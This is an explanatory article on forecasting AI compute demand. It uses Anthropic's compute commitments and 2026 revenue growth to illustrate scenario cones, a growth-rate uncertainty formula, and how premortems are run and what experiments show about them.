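# Premortems and Scenario Cones in Forecasting AI Compute Demand

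## Why AI compute is ordered ahead of demand, and the question planners ask

A scenario cone, or cone of uncertainty, is a range of possible outcomes that widens with time. In a premortem, people assume that a plan has already failed and write down why. Both methods are older than the present AI boom, and AI companies now have a use for them because they place expensive orders for chips and data centers a year or more before they know how much they will need. In a thought experiment, which is a looser method, a planner supposes that one fact about the world is different and works out what would follow.

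Compute is the processing capacity that companies use to train and run AI models. Engineers measure it in arithmetic operations when they describe training a single model and in chips when they place an order. Finance departments measure it in dollars. Data center planners measure it in gigawatts because a site's power supply limits how many chips it can run. A gigawatt is a billion watts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

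Training makes a model by having chips process enormous amounts of text, code and other data and adjust the model's internal numbers until its predictions improve. Inference runs the model to do work for users. Companies measure and sell that work in tokens, units of text about as long as a short word or part of one. A customer who has a model rewrite a large program pays for both the tokens that go in and the tokens that come out.

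The same chips can often be used for both inference and model development. Krishna Rao, the finance chief of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has described running a chip for inference in the morning and for model development in the evening. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, and less than a third of it went on serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Most of the rest went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Forecasting compute demand therefore involves both predicting what customers will buy and deciding how much research to do.

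### Lead times

Compute has to be ordered well before it is needed, because a manufacturer has to make the chips and a builder has to put up a data center with the power and cooling to run them. A new site can also require a grid connection, network upgrades and additional power generation, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) points out. The delay between ordering compute and being able to use it is called the lead time. In its prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares to the public, Anthropic referred to capacity it had bought 12 to 18 months ahead. In April 2026 it signed a deal with Google and the chip designer Broadcom for 5 gigawatts of Google's chips, starting in 2027.

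Some compute is available sooner. In May 2026, just after Anthropic had taken capacity at a SpaceX data center in Memphis, Rao said the company looks for such compute wherever it can, but these deals supply a shrinking fraction of its total as it grows. They are also expensive. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month to use Nvidia chips, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026), and it warned investors that more short-term compute could reduce its margins.

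Long lead times can keep a fast-growing company from adding compute as quickly as it adds customers. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic's run-rate revenue, which is recent sales scaled up to a full year, rose from about $9 billion to more than $30 billion, but little new compute arrived to match. Rao said the company might have settled its delivery schedule 12 months earlier, when its revenue was a small fraction of what it had become. It had to serve the new customers mostly by getting more work out of the chips it already had.

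### Two ways to be wrong

In *Anthropic’s CFO Reveals the Compute Gamble That Could Sink Any AI Company*, Phillips (2026) quotes Rao as saying, "If you buy too much compute, you go out of business." A company that orders too little, he continued, can't meet its customers' needs and drops behind the frontier, meaning it no longer has the most capable models. He described the two outcomes as the same thing.

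Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had put numbers on the first error in February 2026. Anthropic's revenue had been growing roughly tenfold a year, from $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and $9 to $10 billion in 2025. Two more years at that pace would bring it to about $1 trillion in 2027. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't "really understand the risks they're taking"* (2026) reports him saying that he could buy $1 trillion of compute to start at the end of that year, but that no hedge could save the company if revenue then came to $800 billion. If growth is fivefold a year, or if the expected growth comes a year late, "then you go bankrupt," he said. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) also quotes this passage.

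Fivefold growth for two years turns $10 billion into $250 billion, a quarter of the bill. A one-year delay on the tenfold path leaves revenue at $100 billion, a tenth of the bill. Amodei chose an extreme case, since a company that commits every dollar it hopes to earn has no room for a shortfall. A buyer who ordered $200 billion of compute could pay for it in the fivefold case, but not after the one-year delay. Still, on a steep growth path, a modest error in timing becomes an enormous error in dollars. The timing is hard to know even for someone confident about the technology. Amodei expected models at the level of Nobel Prize winners within a few years, but a cure that such a model invented would still have to go through manufacturing and regulatory approval before anyone paid for it.

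Anthropic's contracts make ordering too much compute more dangerous. Kahn (2026) explains in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic must pay much of what it has promised to cloud providers however much its models are used, while many of its customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. If customers pull back, Anthropic's income can fall within weeks while it still owes payments for years.

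Ordering too little compute does its damage more slowly. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told Bloomberg TV in May 2026 that "there's not a lot of compute in 2026" and that businesses wanting the company's models had left its sales team "run ragged," according to Observer's *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar and Anthropic’s Krishna Rao Are Racing For Compute* (2026). A company short of compute has to ration it. Anthropic's Krishna Rao said his company keeps a minimum amount for developing new models and will not go below it even when that makes customers harder to serve, so a shortage affects customers first. If the shortage is severe enough to limit research too, the next model will be late or weaker, and a rival may have a better one by then.

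So Rao is right to call the two errors the "same thing" in seriousness, but they unfold somewhat differently. A company that is short of compute can rent some at a high price, raise its own prices or put customers on a waiting list. A company with too much can put the spare chips to good use in research, but it still owes the rent, and the research brings in no money for months.

Even a company that orders the right amount of compute can fail to meet demand if the chips arrive late, or have chips sitting idle if customers come later than expected. In Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026), a contributor who works with large companies says that Anthropic controls neither when customers will want the capacity nor when it will arrive.

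### The Rao interview

Rao described how Anthropic plans around all this in the May 13, 2026 episode of *Invest Like the Best*, Patrick O'Shaughnessy's investing podcast. Sozai's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment* is a machine-made transcript of the episode that does not name the speakers, but readers can tell from the exchange who is asking and who is answering, and both Observer and Phillips attribute several of the main remarks to Rao.

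Rao said he spends 30 to 40 percent of his time on compute, and that the first difficulty is compounding. When a business grows exponentially, "really small movements in monthly or weekly growth rates" lead to very different outcomes a year or two later. People tend to expect linear growth, and Rao said he does too. When he joined Anthropic in 2024, it had about $250 million of run-rate revenue and a plan to reach $1 billion. He recalled responding, "Great, in what year?" He admitted that Amodei has predicted revenue much better than he has.

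Anthropic's planners consider a range of scenarios rather than a single forecast. They pick different points in the cone over a one-to-two-year period and work backwards from each. Suppose that at one point, a year and a half away, revenue is five times today's level. The planners ask how much compute the company would need then to stay at the frontier, serve its customers, and let its own employees use the models. Then they ask what contracts they would have to sign now to have that compute in time. Rao said Anthropic could earn billions of dollars by selling the compute its employees use, but it forgoes the money because the models help build their successors.

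Rao said openly that Anthropic wants to be toward the top end of the cone and has to plan for that. In his view, what matters most is what happens when a company has bought compute for one point in the cone and ends up at another, and he named several protections against this. Anthropic writes flexibility into its contracts, can move work among three families of chips, from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, and keeps improving how efficiently it uses them. It has also raised a great deal of money, which Rao attributed more to the cone of uncertainty than to any need to cover losses. It also revises its view whenever something changes, because a forecast left unchanged until the next quarterly board meeting may rest on an assumption that stopped being true a month ago.

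Rao attached no probabilities to these points. Forecasters often mark the edges of a range by percentiles. By that convention, the low end of a cone is the part below its 10th percentile, and demand has a one-in-ten chance of falling there.

O'Shaughnessy remarked that they had talked mostly about the high end of the cone, because that was where the business had been. He asked what could move the business to the low end, and proposed "some sort of premortem" in which they would suppose that, a year from now, Anthropic turned out to have needed far less compute than it had thought, and explain why.

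Rao began with diffusion, the spread of AI use through firms and households. He said that customers' use of the models is still catching up with the models' capabilities, and that these customers work in large organizations with long-established tools and habits. If diffusion "hits a wall or slows down," revenue growth could slow too.

His second answer was that the scaling laws, the measured regularities in how models improve with more training compute and data, might slow or stop holding. Anthropic saw no sign of a slowdown, but Rao said it would be silly to claim complete certainty. He did not explain how a plateau would reduce the need for compute, but earlier in the interview he had attributed most of the company's growth to new uses opened up by new models. If models stopped improving, that source of demand would weaken, and a company would have less reason to pay for ever larger training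 runs.

The last answer was competition. Anthropic was at the frontier, in his view, and had to stay there, and "that's not guaranteed either."

The third cause, Anthropic falling behind, concerns one company. Many of its customers would take their work to a rival, which would then need more chips, so Anthropic could be ruined while total demand for compute hardly moved. The other two causes, slow diffusion and a plateau in model capability, could reduce demand across the whole industry, and there might be no rival eager to take over the spare capacity. A planner at Anthropic has to worry about all three causes, while a planner at a chip maker that sells to every large AI company can worry much less about which of them is ahead.

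Rao's list may not be complete. He gave it in about a minute and a half, alone and in public, a few weeks before his company filed confidentially for a stock market listing, and Anthropic's planners may well keep a longer one. All three causes work through weaker demand for what Anthropic sells. None involves a change in how much compute a given piece of work requires, although Rao had said earlier that a new model can sometimes process tokens several times as efficiently as the one before.

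### Compute needed, obtained and paid for

O'Shaughnessy asked about compute that Anthropic turned out not to need. When Rao was asked what would happen if Anthropic's capacity doubled overnight, he said the company would put the new chips to work very rapidly. "Needed" therefore has to mean more than "usable." A workable definition is the compute a company would choose to pay for if it could decide on the day, knowing what its customers want and what its research is worth.

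Compute obtained is the capacity that is installed and working. Compute paid for is the capacity the company owes money for, whether or not it is used. Suppose a company signs for 5 gigawatts to start in 2028. By then, builders have finished 4 gigawatts, and customers and researchers have enough work worth paying for to fill 3. The company needs 3 gigawatts and has obtained 4. Whether it pays for 3, 4 or 5 depends on its contracts.

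Forecasters go wrong when they infer one of these quantities from another. Anthropic told investors that it had consistently lacked the compute to meet customer demand. During such a shortage, records of use show how much compute the company obtained, so a forecaster who extends that curve is projecting supply rather than demand. Revenue is also a poor guide, because a cone of revenue does not convert into a cone of compute at a fixed rate. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue rose fourteenfold, while its spending on compute and infrastructure rose less than fourfold, according to figures from Tom's Hardware.

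The gap between the compute a company needs and the compute it must pay for is the one that can bankrupt it, and its size depends on the company's contracts. Anthropic can end its SpaceX deal from early 2027 with 90 days' notice. But CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (2026) reports that Anthropic must pay Google the difference if it spends less there than it promised, and that similar terms apply at Amazon. By November 2026 Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, came to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). That month Amodei told CNBC that it was difficult to predict how much compute the company would need, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says predicting compute demand is difficult* (2026).

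## How a scenario cone is built from growth rates

Before Krishna Rao's planners can pick a point in the cone and work backwards to the contracts it would require, someone has to choose the growth assumptions that determine how steeply the cone rises and how fast it widens. The planners also have to agree on what the edge of the cone means, which differs considerably between fields.

### Cones with and without probabilities

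The most familiar cone is the one on hurricane maps. The National Hurricane Center's *Definition of the NHC Track Forecast Cone* explains how forecasters draw it. They put a circle around the storm's predicted position at each of eight times, from 12 hours to five days ahead, and the cone encloses the area the circles sweep out. They size each circle to contain two-thirds of the Hurricane Center's forecast errors from the previous five years. For Atlantic storms in 2026, the radius is 39 nautical miles at one day, 95 at three days and 200 at five.

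The cone's width therefore comes from the record of past forecasts, and it is the same for a steady storm as for an erratic one. A storm's center should leave the cone about one time in three, as PreventionWeb points out, yet people were surprised when it did. In 2026 the National Hurricane Center added an experimental version that covers 90 percent of possible tracks, according to Ocean News' *National Hurricane Center to Issue New Forecast Cone Graphics*. An AI company cannot easily copy this method, because the method requires years of forecasts made in the same way, along with their outcomes. Anthropic has been selling its models for only a few years, so it has few year-ahead forecasts to check.

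The software engineer Barry Boehm drew a cone for project costs in his 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*. He estimated that at the start of a project, the final cost could be anywhere from a quarter of the estimate to four times it, and that the range shrinks as the team settles the requirements and the design. He based the first version largely on his own judgment, and people commonly treat its edges as rough bounds without assigning them a probability. Boehm's cone narrows with time because it describes a single final figure that gets closer. A compute planner's range for demand in December 2027 should narrow in the same way as the date approaches, but the planner has to place orders while the range is still wide. Narrowing is also not guaranteed, since Todd Little reported in *IEEE Software* in 2006 that at one software company the range of error stayed nearly the same from the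 start of a project to the end.

Futurists draw cones without numerical probabilities. Charles Taylor, at the US Army War College, drew a "cone of plausibility" around 1990 to hold several different worlds that a strategist should take seriously. In 1994, Trevor Hancock and Clement Bezold divided futures into possible, plausible, probable and preferable, and Joseph Voros later drew these categories as nested cones. Only the "probable" cone concerns likelihood, and Hancock, Bezold and Voros gave no numbers for it. A future belongs in the plausible cone if someone can explain how it might come about from what we know now.

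The Bank of England began publishing its inflation forecast as a fan chart in 1996, with shaded bands that together cover 90 percent of the outcomes it expects. Its policymakers start from past forecast errors and then widen, narrow or tilt the fan by judgment, so the probabilities are partly subjective. In a 2024 review for the Bank, Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, recommended dropping the fan charts and publishing a few worked scenarios instead.

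Rao's cone, which has no probabilities attached, is closest to Taylor's. A cone like this is enough for deciding which futures to prepare for, but deciding how much to pay for protection against the low end also requires an estimate of how likely the low end is.

### What is already determined

Pierre Wack, who led scenario planning at Royal Dutch/Shell in the 1970s, thought ranges alone were of little use to managers. In two 1985 *Harvard Business Review* articles, he complained that Shell's first scenarios had merely put numbers on uncertainties everyone could already see, such as the price of oil. He wanted planners to separate what is uncertain from what is predetermined, meaning events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have yet to unfold. In his example, anyone who knows that heavy monsoon rain has fallen on the upper Ganges can predict that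 towns downstream will flood, and roughly on which day.

When lead times run to 12 or 18 months, most of the chips that will arrive in the coming year are already under contract. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts in 2025, 5 in 2026, 9.5 in 2027 and more than 15 in 2028. Customers' decisions next month can hardly change the first two figures.

Much of the spending is also fixed in advance. Anthropic has committed to spend $900.9 billion, of which about $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. Anthropic's run-rate revenue on that date was $71 billion, so if revenue had stopped growing then, these payments would have taken nearly all of the next year's revenue.

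Some orders are firmer than others. According to Tom's Hardware's list of the contracts, Anthropic can leave its $161.2 billion of Broadcom leases only if there is a default, and it owes Amazon at least $110 billion through April 2036 unless Amazon breaks the agreement. Those sums are about as predetermined as any in a business plan. Nscale, a data center company with a contract worth up to $44.6 billion, bills only for capacity that it delivers and Anthropic accepts. The SpaceX deal is worth up to $120.5 billion, but Anthropic can leave it early, so most of that sum is uncertain.

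Delivery can also fail because contracted capacity, unlike the rain in Wack's example, depends on lenders. Anthropic's suppliers borrow to buy chips and build data centers, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that if this financing becomes unavailable, "contracted capacity may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered," as quoted in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026).

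For the next year or so, a planner can draw the compute the company will obtain as a fairly narrow band and the compute it will need as a much wider cone. Beyond the lead time, the company can still choose how much compute to obtain, and it needs the demand cone to make that choice.

### The width of the cone

Suppose that demand for compute, measured in gigawatts, is D₀ today and grows at a steady rate g each month. After T months it is

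D(T) = D₀·exp(gT)

A rate of 0.20 means growth of about 22 percent a month, because exp(0.20) is about 1.22. Taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line, ln D(T) = ln D₀ + gT, which makes errors easier to follow.

The planner's estimate of g has an error with standard deviation s. The error is the same every month, so after T months the forecast of log demand is off by T times the error in g. This contributes a standard deviation of sT, or a variance of s²T², to the forecast.

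Demand also jumps from month to month, as when a large customer arrives or a product launch slips. Let v be the standard deviation of these monthly shocks. If they are independent, good months partly cancel bad ones. Their variances add up, giving v²T after T months, and the standard deviation grows only with the square root of time. Putting the two sources together, and assuming that they are unrelated, gives

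standard deviation of log demand = √(s²T² + v²T)

If log demand follows a bell curve, 80 percent of outcomes lie within 1.28 standard deviations of the middle. The planner multiplies the median by exp(1.28 × standard deviation) to get the upper edge of this range and divides by the same factor to get the lower edge. The lower edge is the 10th percentile, which is the bottom of the cone.

In an illustrative case, g = 0.20, s = 0.05 and v = 0.10. This growth rate is close to 0.19 a month, the equivalent of the tenfold annual growth that Anthropic had recorded up to 2025. With s = 0.05, the planner sees about a two-thirds chance that the true rate lies between 0.15 and 0.25, or between sixfold and twentyfold a year. At 12 months the median is exp(2.4), or 11 times today's demand. Uncertainty about the growth rate contributes 0.36 to the variance and the shocks contribute 0.12, which gives a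 standard deviation of 0.69. The edges of the cone lie a factor of 2.4 above and below the median.

| Months ahead | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Share of variance due to the growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4 times today | 1.8 times | 2.4 times | 43% |
| 6 | 2.0 times | 3.3 times | 5.5 times | 60% |
| 12 | 4.5 times | 11 times | 27 times | 75% |
| 18 | 10 times | 37 times | 131 times | 82% |
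| 24 | 23 times | 121 times | 640 times | 86% |

Shocks add more to the cone's width for the first four months, and uncertainty about the growth rate adds more after that. For a planner who orders two years ahead, halving the size of the shocks, v, would narrow the range only from 23–640 to 25–580, while halving the uncertainty in the growth rate, s, would narrow it to 45–330.

Halving s is hard. If growth were steady, a planner who had watched it for n months could estimate the rate to within about v/√n. Four months of data would give s = 0.05, and 16 months would give 0.025. By then the growth rate may well have changed, so the older months would be of little use for predicting the next ones.

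Shortening the lead time helps more. A company that could order 6 months ahead would face a range of 2 to 5.5 times today's demand, while one that must order 18 months ahead faces a range of 10 to 131 times. This is one reason to pay extra for short-term capacity.

The upper edge of the cone needs to be checked for plausibility. If today's demand is 5 gigawatts, 640 times as much is 3,200 gigawatts, more than twice the generating capacity of the United States. The formula doesn't account for limits on electricity supply, so a planner has to lower the upper edge by hand.

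### The low end can still be growth

In the illustrative case, a company at the 10th percentile has more than quadrupled its need for compute in a year. Over long periods, the lower edge of the cone rises by about 0.136 a month, or roughly fivefold a year. A company can therefore land in the low end of its cone while nearly all of its internal charts show growth.

A buyer can also go bankrupt at the 10th percentile of the cone. If it ordered for the median, it needs only 41 percent of what it bought at 12 months and 19 percent at 24 months. This is close to the case Dario Amodei warned about, in which revenue grows fivefold a year when the plan said tenfold. Two years of fivefold growth multiplies revenue by 25, and the 10th percentile at 24 months is 23. On these numbers, there is about a one in nine chance that revenue grows 25-fold or less, which Amodei said would ruin an overcommitted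 buyer. The numbers are illustrative, but they show how a buyer could be ruined without a crash.

Planners can also overbuy if they mistake the average for the median. In a steep cone, a few very large outcomes pull the average far above the median. At 24 months, the average is 281 times today's demand, while the median is 121 times. A finance team that multiplies the demand in each scenario by its probability and adds up the results will get roughly the average, which demand has only about a one-in-four chance of reaching.

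The formula is least reliable about declines in demand. It puts the chance that demand will be lower in a year than it is today at about 1 in 4,000, which no planner should believe. The formula assumes that growth keeps to one steady rate plus some noise, so it leaves out events such as a recession, a rival's breakthrough or a new law. Planners have to identify these separately and add them.

### Anthropic's growth in 2026

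In 2025, Anthropic expected its run-rate revenue to reach about $26 billion in 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (2025). That would have been almost three times its run-rate revenue at the end of 2025, which was roughly $9 billion.

It passed that level within about three months. At the company's developer conference in May 2026, Amodei said Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth, but revenue and usage had grown 80-fold in the first quarter on an annualized basis (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter*). The article's headline leaves out "annualized." Growth of 80-fold a year is a tripling each quarter, while 80-fold growth in one quarter would have taken Anthropic from $9 billion to $720 billion by the end of March.

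Tenfold growth was also the top of Anthropic's planned range. CEOInterviews' *Dario Amodei on company growth* quotes him saying the plans covered "anything from it only grows a little to it grows 10x." So Anthropic's growth rate in the first quarter was above the top of its cone.

Growth then slowed. Anthropic's revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter (Understanding AI, *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*), $11.555 billion in the second and $16.956 billion in the third (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Dividing one quarter's revenue by the previous quarter's and raising the result to the fourth power gives the annualized growth factor.

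| Step | Growth over the step | Annualized | Monthly rate g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the planned range | | 10-fold | 0.19 |
| During the first quarter, per Amodei | 3.0 times | 80-fold | 0.37 |
| First-quarter to second-quarter revenue | 2.44 times | 36-fold | 0.30 |
| Second-quarter to third-quarter revenue | 1.47 times | 4.6-fold | 0.13 |
| Run-rate revenue, September 30 to October 31 | 1.14 times | 4.9-fold | 0.13 |

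By then, rivals were cutting prices and customers were watching their spending. Growth of 4.6-fold a year is still extraordinary, but it is less than half the rate assumed at the top of the plan and slightly below the fivefold growth in Amodei's bankruptcy example.

The plan looks much better over the full year. Anthropic's run-rate revenue was $81 billion at the end of October, nine times the level at the end of 2025. It could reach $100 billion by the end of December, according to Geo News' *Anthropic eyes $2tr valuation as IPO plans gather pace* (2026). That would be elevenfold growth, just above the top of the range. The illustrative cone, started in January 2026, would also have done well over ten months, because its 80 percent range of 3.5 to 16 times included the actual growth. But at three months revenue had tripled, while the cone's upper edge was only 2.4 times. Under the formula,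 the chance of that was about 1 in 65.

A correct forecast for December did not help in March, because compute has to be available when customers use it. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained about tightening limits, and some said they had cancelled. Anthropic doubled several limits once it had the SpaceX capacity in Memphis, which came to 220,000 Nvidia chips and 300 megawatts of power.

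The record also suggests that s = 0.05 is too small. Extending the first quarter's growth rate for a year gives 80-fold growth, while extending the rate from the same company six months later, in the third quarter, gives less than fivefold. With s = 0.10, the range at 12 months runs from 2.2 to 55 times today's demand.

Even with a larger s, the calculation assumes that the growth rate is constant but unknown, and in 2026 the rate was plainly changing. If the rate drifts by a random step of size u each month, the drift adds roughly u²T³/3 to the variance, and this term grows faster with T than either of the others. In the illustrative case, a u of 0.02 lowers the 10th percentile from 4.5 to 3.7 times today's demand at 12 months, and from 23 to 11 times at 24 months.

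The hurricane cone widens in a similar way at long range. In the simple formula, which assumes a fixed rate, doubling the time ahead can at most double the width. The Atlantic circles grow by a factor of 2.6, from 77 nautical miles at 60 hours to 200 at 120 hours. A drifting rate can produce this faster widening.

### Why revenue is an imperfect stand-in for compute

These growth figures all measure revenue, though Amodei's 80-fold also covered usage. Revenue depends on prices as well as use. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown at an annualized rate of 5.3-fold, so use slowed somewhat less than revenue did.

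Revenue also leaves out the customers a shortage turns away, so during the spring its growth probably understated growth in demand.

Companies typically calculate run-rate revenue by multiplying the latest month's revenue by 12 (Willison, 2026), so one unusually good month counts twelve times and inflates the figure.

The amount of compute used per dollar of revenue also changes, and this makes the largest difference. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic earned $0.40 for every dollar it spent on compute in the first quarter of 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Over those 15 months, revenue rose about 31-fold and compute spending about sixfold. A planner who had increased the compute budget in line with revenue would have bought about five times as much compute as needed.

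On a logarithmic scale, the correction subtracts growth in revenue per dollar of compute from revenue growth. Revenue per dollar of compute rose by about 0.11 a month. If that trend continues and revenue grows at 0.20 a month, compute spending grows at only 0.09 a month, or about threefold a year. This is similar to Parekh's figures for Anthropic's capacity, which grows 3.6-fold in 2026 and roughly doubles in 2027.

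With the slower growth (g = 0.09) and s and v as before, the 10th percentile at 12 months is only 1.2 times today's compute, compared with 4.5 times in the revenue cone. The planner's uncertainty about the efficiency trend widens the cone further. If that uncertainty is as large as the uncertainty about revenue growth, the 10th percentile falls to about 0.9 times today's level. A company with rapidly growing sales can then still face a one-in-ten chance of needing less compute in a year than it uses now.

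The efficiency trend may not continue at 0.11 a month. Part of the past rise came from the shortage. Anthropic had ordered its compute long before demand surged, so the same chips earned more. In the third quarter the company bought $5.0 billion of the more expensive short-term compute, according to Rijo, and revenue per dollar of compute fell. Some of that fall reflects the price of the chips rather than their number, so a planner deciding how many gigawatts to order should forecast in gigawatts and then convert to dollars.

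## How a premortem is run, and what experiments show

The growth-rate formula leaves out recessions, new laws and rivals' breakthroughs, so planners need another way to find events that could put demand at the bottom of the cone. One way is a premortem, a short group exercise that the psychologist Gary Klein designed. It uses prospective hindsight, which means explaining a future event as if it had already happened. Managers have adopted the exercise eagerly, but researchers have tested it little.

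### Klein's procedure

Klein argued that people who see a weakness in a plan often keep quiet during planning. If the leader asks what might go wrong, anyone who answers risks looking disloyal. In *Performing a Project Premortem*, Klein (2007) proposed telling the team that the project has already failed, so that finding faults becomes their assignment.

The team hears the plan first. The leader then announces that the project has failed spectacularly, and everyone spends the next few minutes writing down, alone, every reason they can think of for the failure. Klein especially wants the reasons people would normally hold back for fear of seeming impolite. Next, each person reads out one reason, beginning with the project manager, and they keep taking turns until the group has recorded every reason. After the session, the project manager reviews the reasons and looks for ways to strengthen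 the plan.

Because participants write before they talk, the first speaker doesn't decide what everyone else thinks about. The project manager speaks first, so the others hear the person with the most at stake admit a weakness.

One of Klein's examples is a project to give military air-campaign planners new computer algorithms. A team member who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting wrote that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a much faster shortcut, which they had been reluctant to mention, and the team adopted it. In another organization, a senior executive wrote that a research project had "failed" because the team had no time to prepare a business case before a corporate review. Nobody had mentioned a deadline during the 90-minute kickoff meeting.

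In both cases, a participant already knew about the problem. A company ordering compute has plenty of such knowledge, spread among salespeople, engineers and lawyers. But a premortem can't reveal whether models will keep improving with scale, because nobody at the company knows.

### A premortem on a compute order

Suppose that in December 2026 an AI company runs 2 gigawatts of chips and is about to sign contracts that will bring it to 10 gigawatts by June 2028. Its planners expect their need for compute to grow at 0.09 a month, the slower rate in the illustrative cone. After 18 months, the cone's median is 5 times the starting compute, or 10 gigawatts, and its 10th percentile is 1.4 times, or 2.8 gigawatts.

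The leader reads out a statement: "It is June 30, 2028. We are paying for 10 gigawatts, and we need less than 3."

The statement includes a date so that everyone explains the same event, since a shortfall in 2027 would probably have different causes from one in 2030. The leader takes the size of the shortfall from the low end of the cone, so the group is explaining something with about a one-in-ten chance of happening. A shortfall of that size is plausible, because a one-year delay in growth would leave the company needing only 3.4 gigawatts. The statement is in gigawatts because a company can meet its sales target and still need fewer chips than it expected. The leader doesn't give a cause, because naming one, such as customers being slow to adopt AI, would lead everyone to write about it.

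Everyone then writes in silence. A salesperson might write that the largest customer had been testing a cheaper rival for months. A chip engineer might write that new software let each chip do twice the work, and a finance analyst might write that the forecast had extended three unusually good months. Krishna Rao's interview had no such step, so his three answers (slow diffusion, a plateau in model capability and a lost lead) are the ones that came to him first.

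When the group pools its lists, the leader can note how many people independently wrote down each reason, because that information is lost once people start talking. The count is only a rough guide, since five people may have read the same news story, and deciding how much weight each reason deserves is a separate step.

Finally, the planner takes each reason and asks what the company would order differently if it were true. Given the salesperson's reason, the company might sign for 7 gigawatts now and pay for an option on the other 3, then decide whether to use the option after the large customer's contract comes up for renewal. If none of the reasons changes the order, the company has gained little from the session.

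The group may need to repeat the premortem. Dickinson's *Team Performance and Reducing Risk* (2018), a business school project from the University of Prince Edward Island, proposes a "midmortem" halfway through a project. The proposal draws on Connie Gersick's 1988 study of eight teams, which found that people become more open to changing how they work around the midpoint and then settle into a routine again. For a compute buyer, the best time to repeat the exercise is before each contract becomes binding.

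Confidentiality is another difficulty. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), writing about national security strategy for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, warn that the results of a premortem may leak and that participants can use it to water down a plan or drag out the process. They ran theirs in a trusted group and kept no written record. An AI company about to sell shares has similar reasons for caution. But without a record, nobody can check in 2028 which of the predicted causes of failure came true.

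### Does it produce more reasons, or better ones?

In his article, Klein cited one study, published in 1989 by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. He wrote that prospective hindsight "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%," and books and blogs have repeated the figure since.

The word "correctly" is a mistake, because Mitchell, Russo and Pennington did not assess the quality of the reasons people gave. As Collins points out in *The premortem*, they found that people gave about 30 percent more reasons when they imagined that an event had certainly happened than when they considered that it might. Collins also attributes the gain to certainty, which suggests that the imagined future date matters mainly as a way of making the failure feel certain.

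A 30 percent increase would turn a list of ten reasons into thirteen. The three extra reasons could be useful even if they are no better than the others, because people tend to forget causes missing from a list. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing Overconfidence* describes an experiment in which hospitality managers estimated how likely various causes of a problem were. The researchers removed six of the twelve causes from one part of the list. If the managers had been aware of the missing causes, they should have moved the probability of those causes to the "all other" category, but they moved very little of it.

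Gallop, Willy and Bischoff published an experiment in 2016 that provides better evidence on quality. They divided 101 experienced program managers and engineers into teams of four to six and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. Each team then had 45 minutes to identify risks in the same plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously used only a contact fuse. A panel of senior faculty scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. According to Collins, the premortem teams found significantly more risks that the panel rated both creative and plausible, and they proposed better changes to the plan. They were also more likely to identify the improbable but serious problems that planners had missed in the real case behind the scenario.

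This result is the most relevant to a compute planner, who also wants to find rare and expensive events. But 101 people in teams of that size make only about 20 teams, roughly ten per method, and the researchers tested only one scenario.

Premortems also helped auditors looking for fraud. According to Dickinson, a 2009 experiment by Trotman, Simnett and Khalifa with 111 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms found that premortems outperformed brainstorming in the number and quality of risks identified.

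But brainstorming is a weak baseline because it doesn't direct people's attention to failure. Researchers at Michigan Tech compared the premortem with a method in which people think about the worst case. When 72 people evaluated their group's plan for an engineering task, the number of reasons they produced did not differ significantly between the two methods, although the kinds of reasons did. When 82 people evaluated a complex and unfamiliar plan, the premortem produced more reasons. So part of the premortem's advantage over brainstorming probably comes from asking about failure at all, and a company that already stress-tests its plans should expect a smaller gain.

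EFCOG, an association of contractors that run US Department of Energy sites, reviewed 39 premortems from almost eight years of projects at the Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina. It says premortems greatly improved teams' ability to identify risks. The review shows that engineers on large, expensive projects find premortems worth repeating, but it doesn't show which risks they would have identified without them.

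### Lower confidence

Experimenters have found more consistently that premortems make people less sure of their plans. In 2010 Veinott, Klein and Wiggins gave 178 university students a plan for responding to an outbreak of H1N1 flu and split them into five groups, which did a premortem, listed pros and cons, listed only cons, wrote a critique or served as a control. The premortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as either kind of list, according to Collins. The students then suggested solutions, and confidence recovered most in the premortem group.

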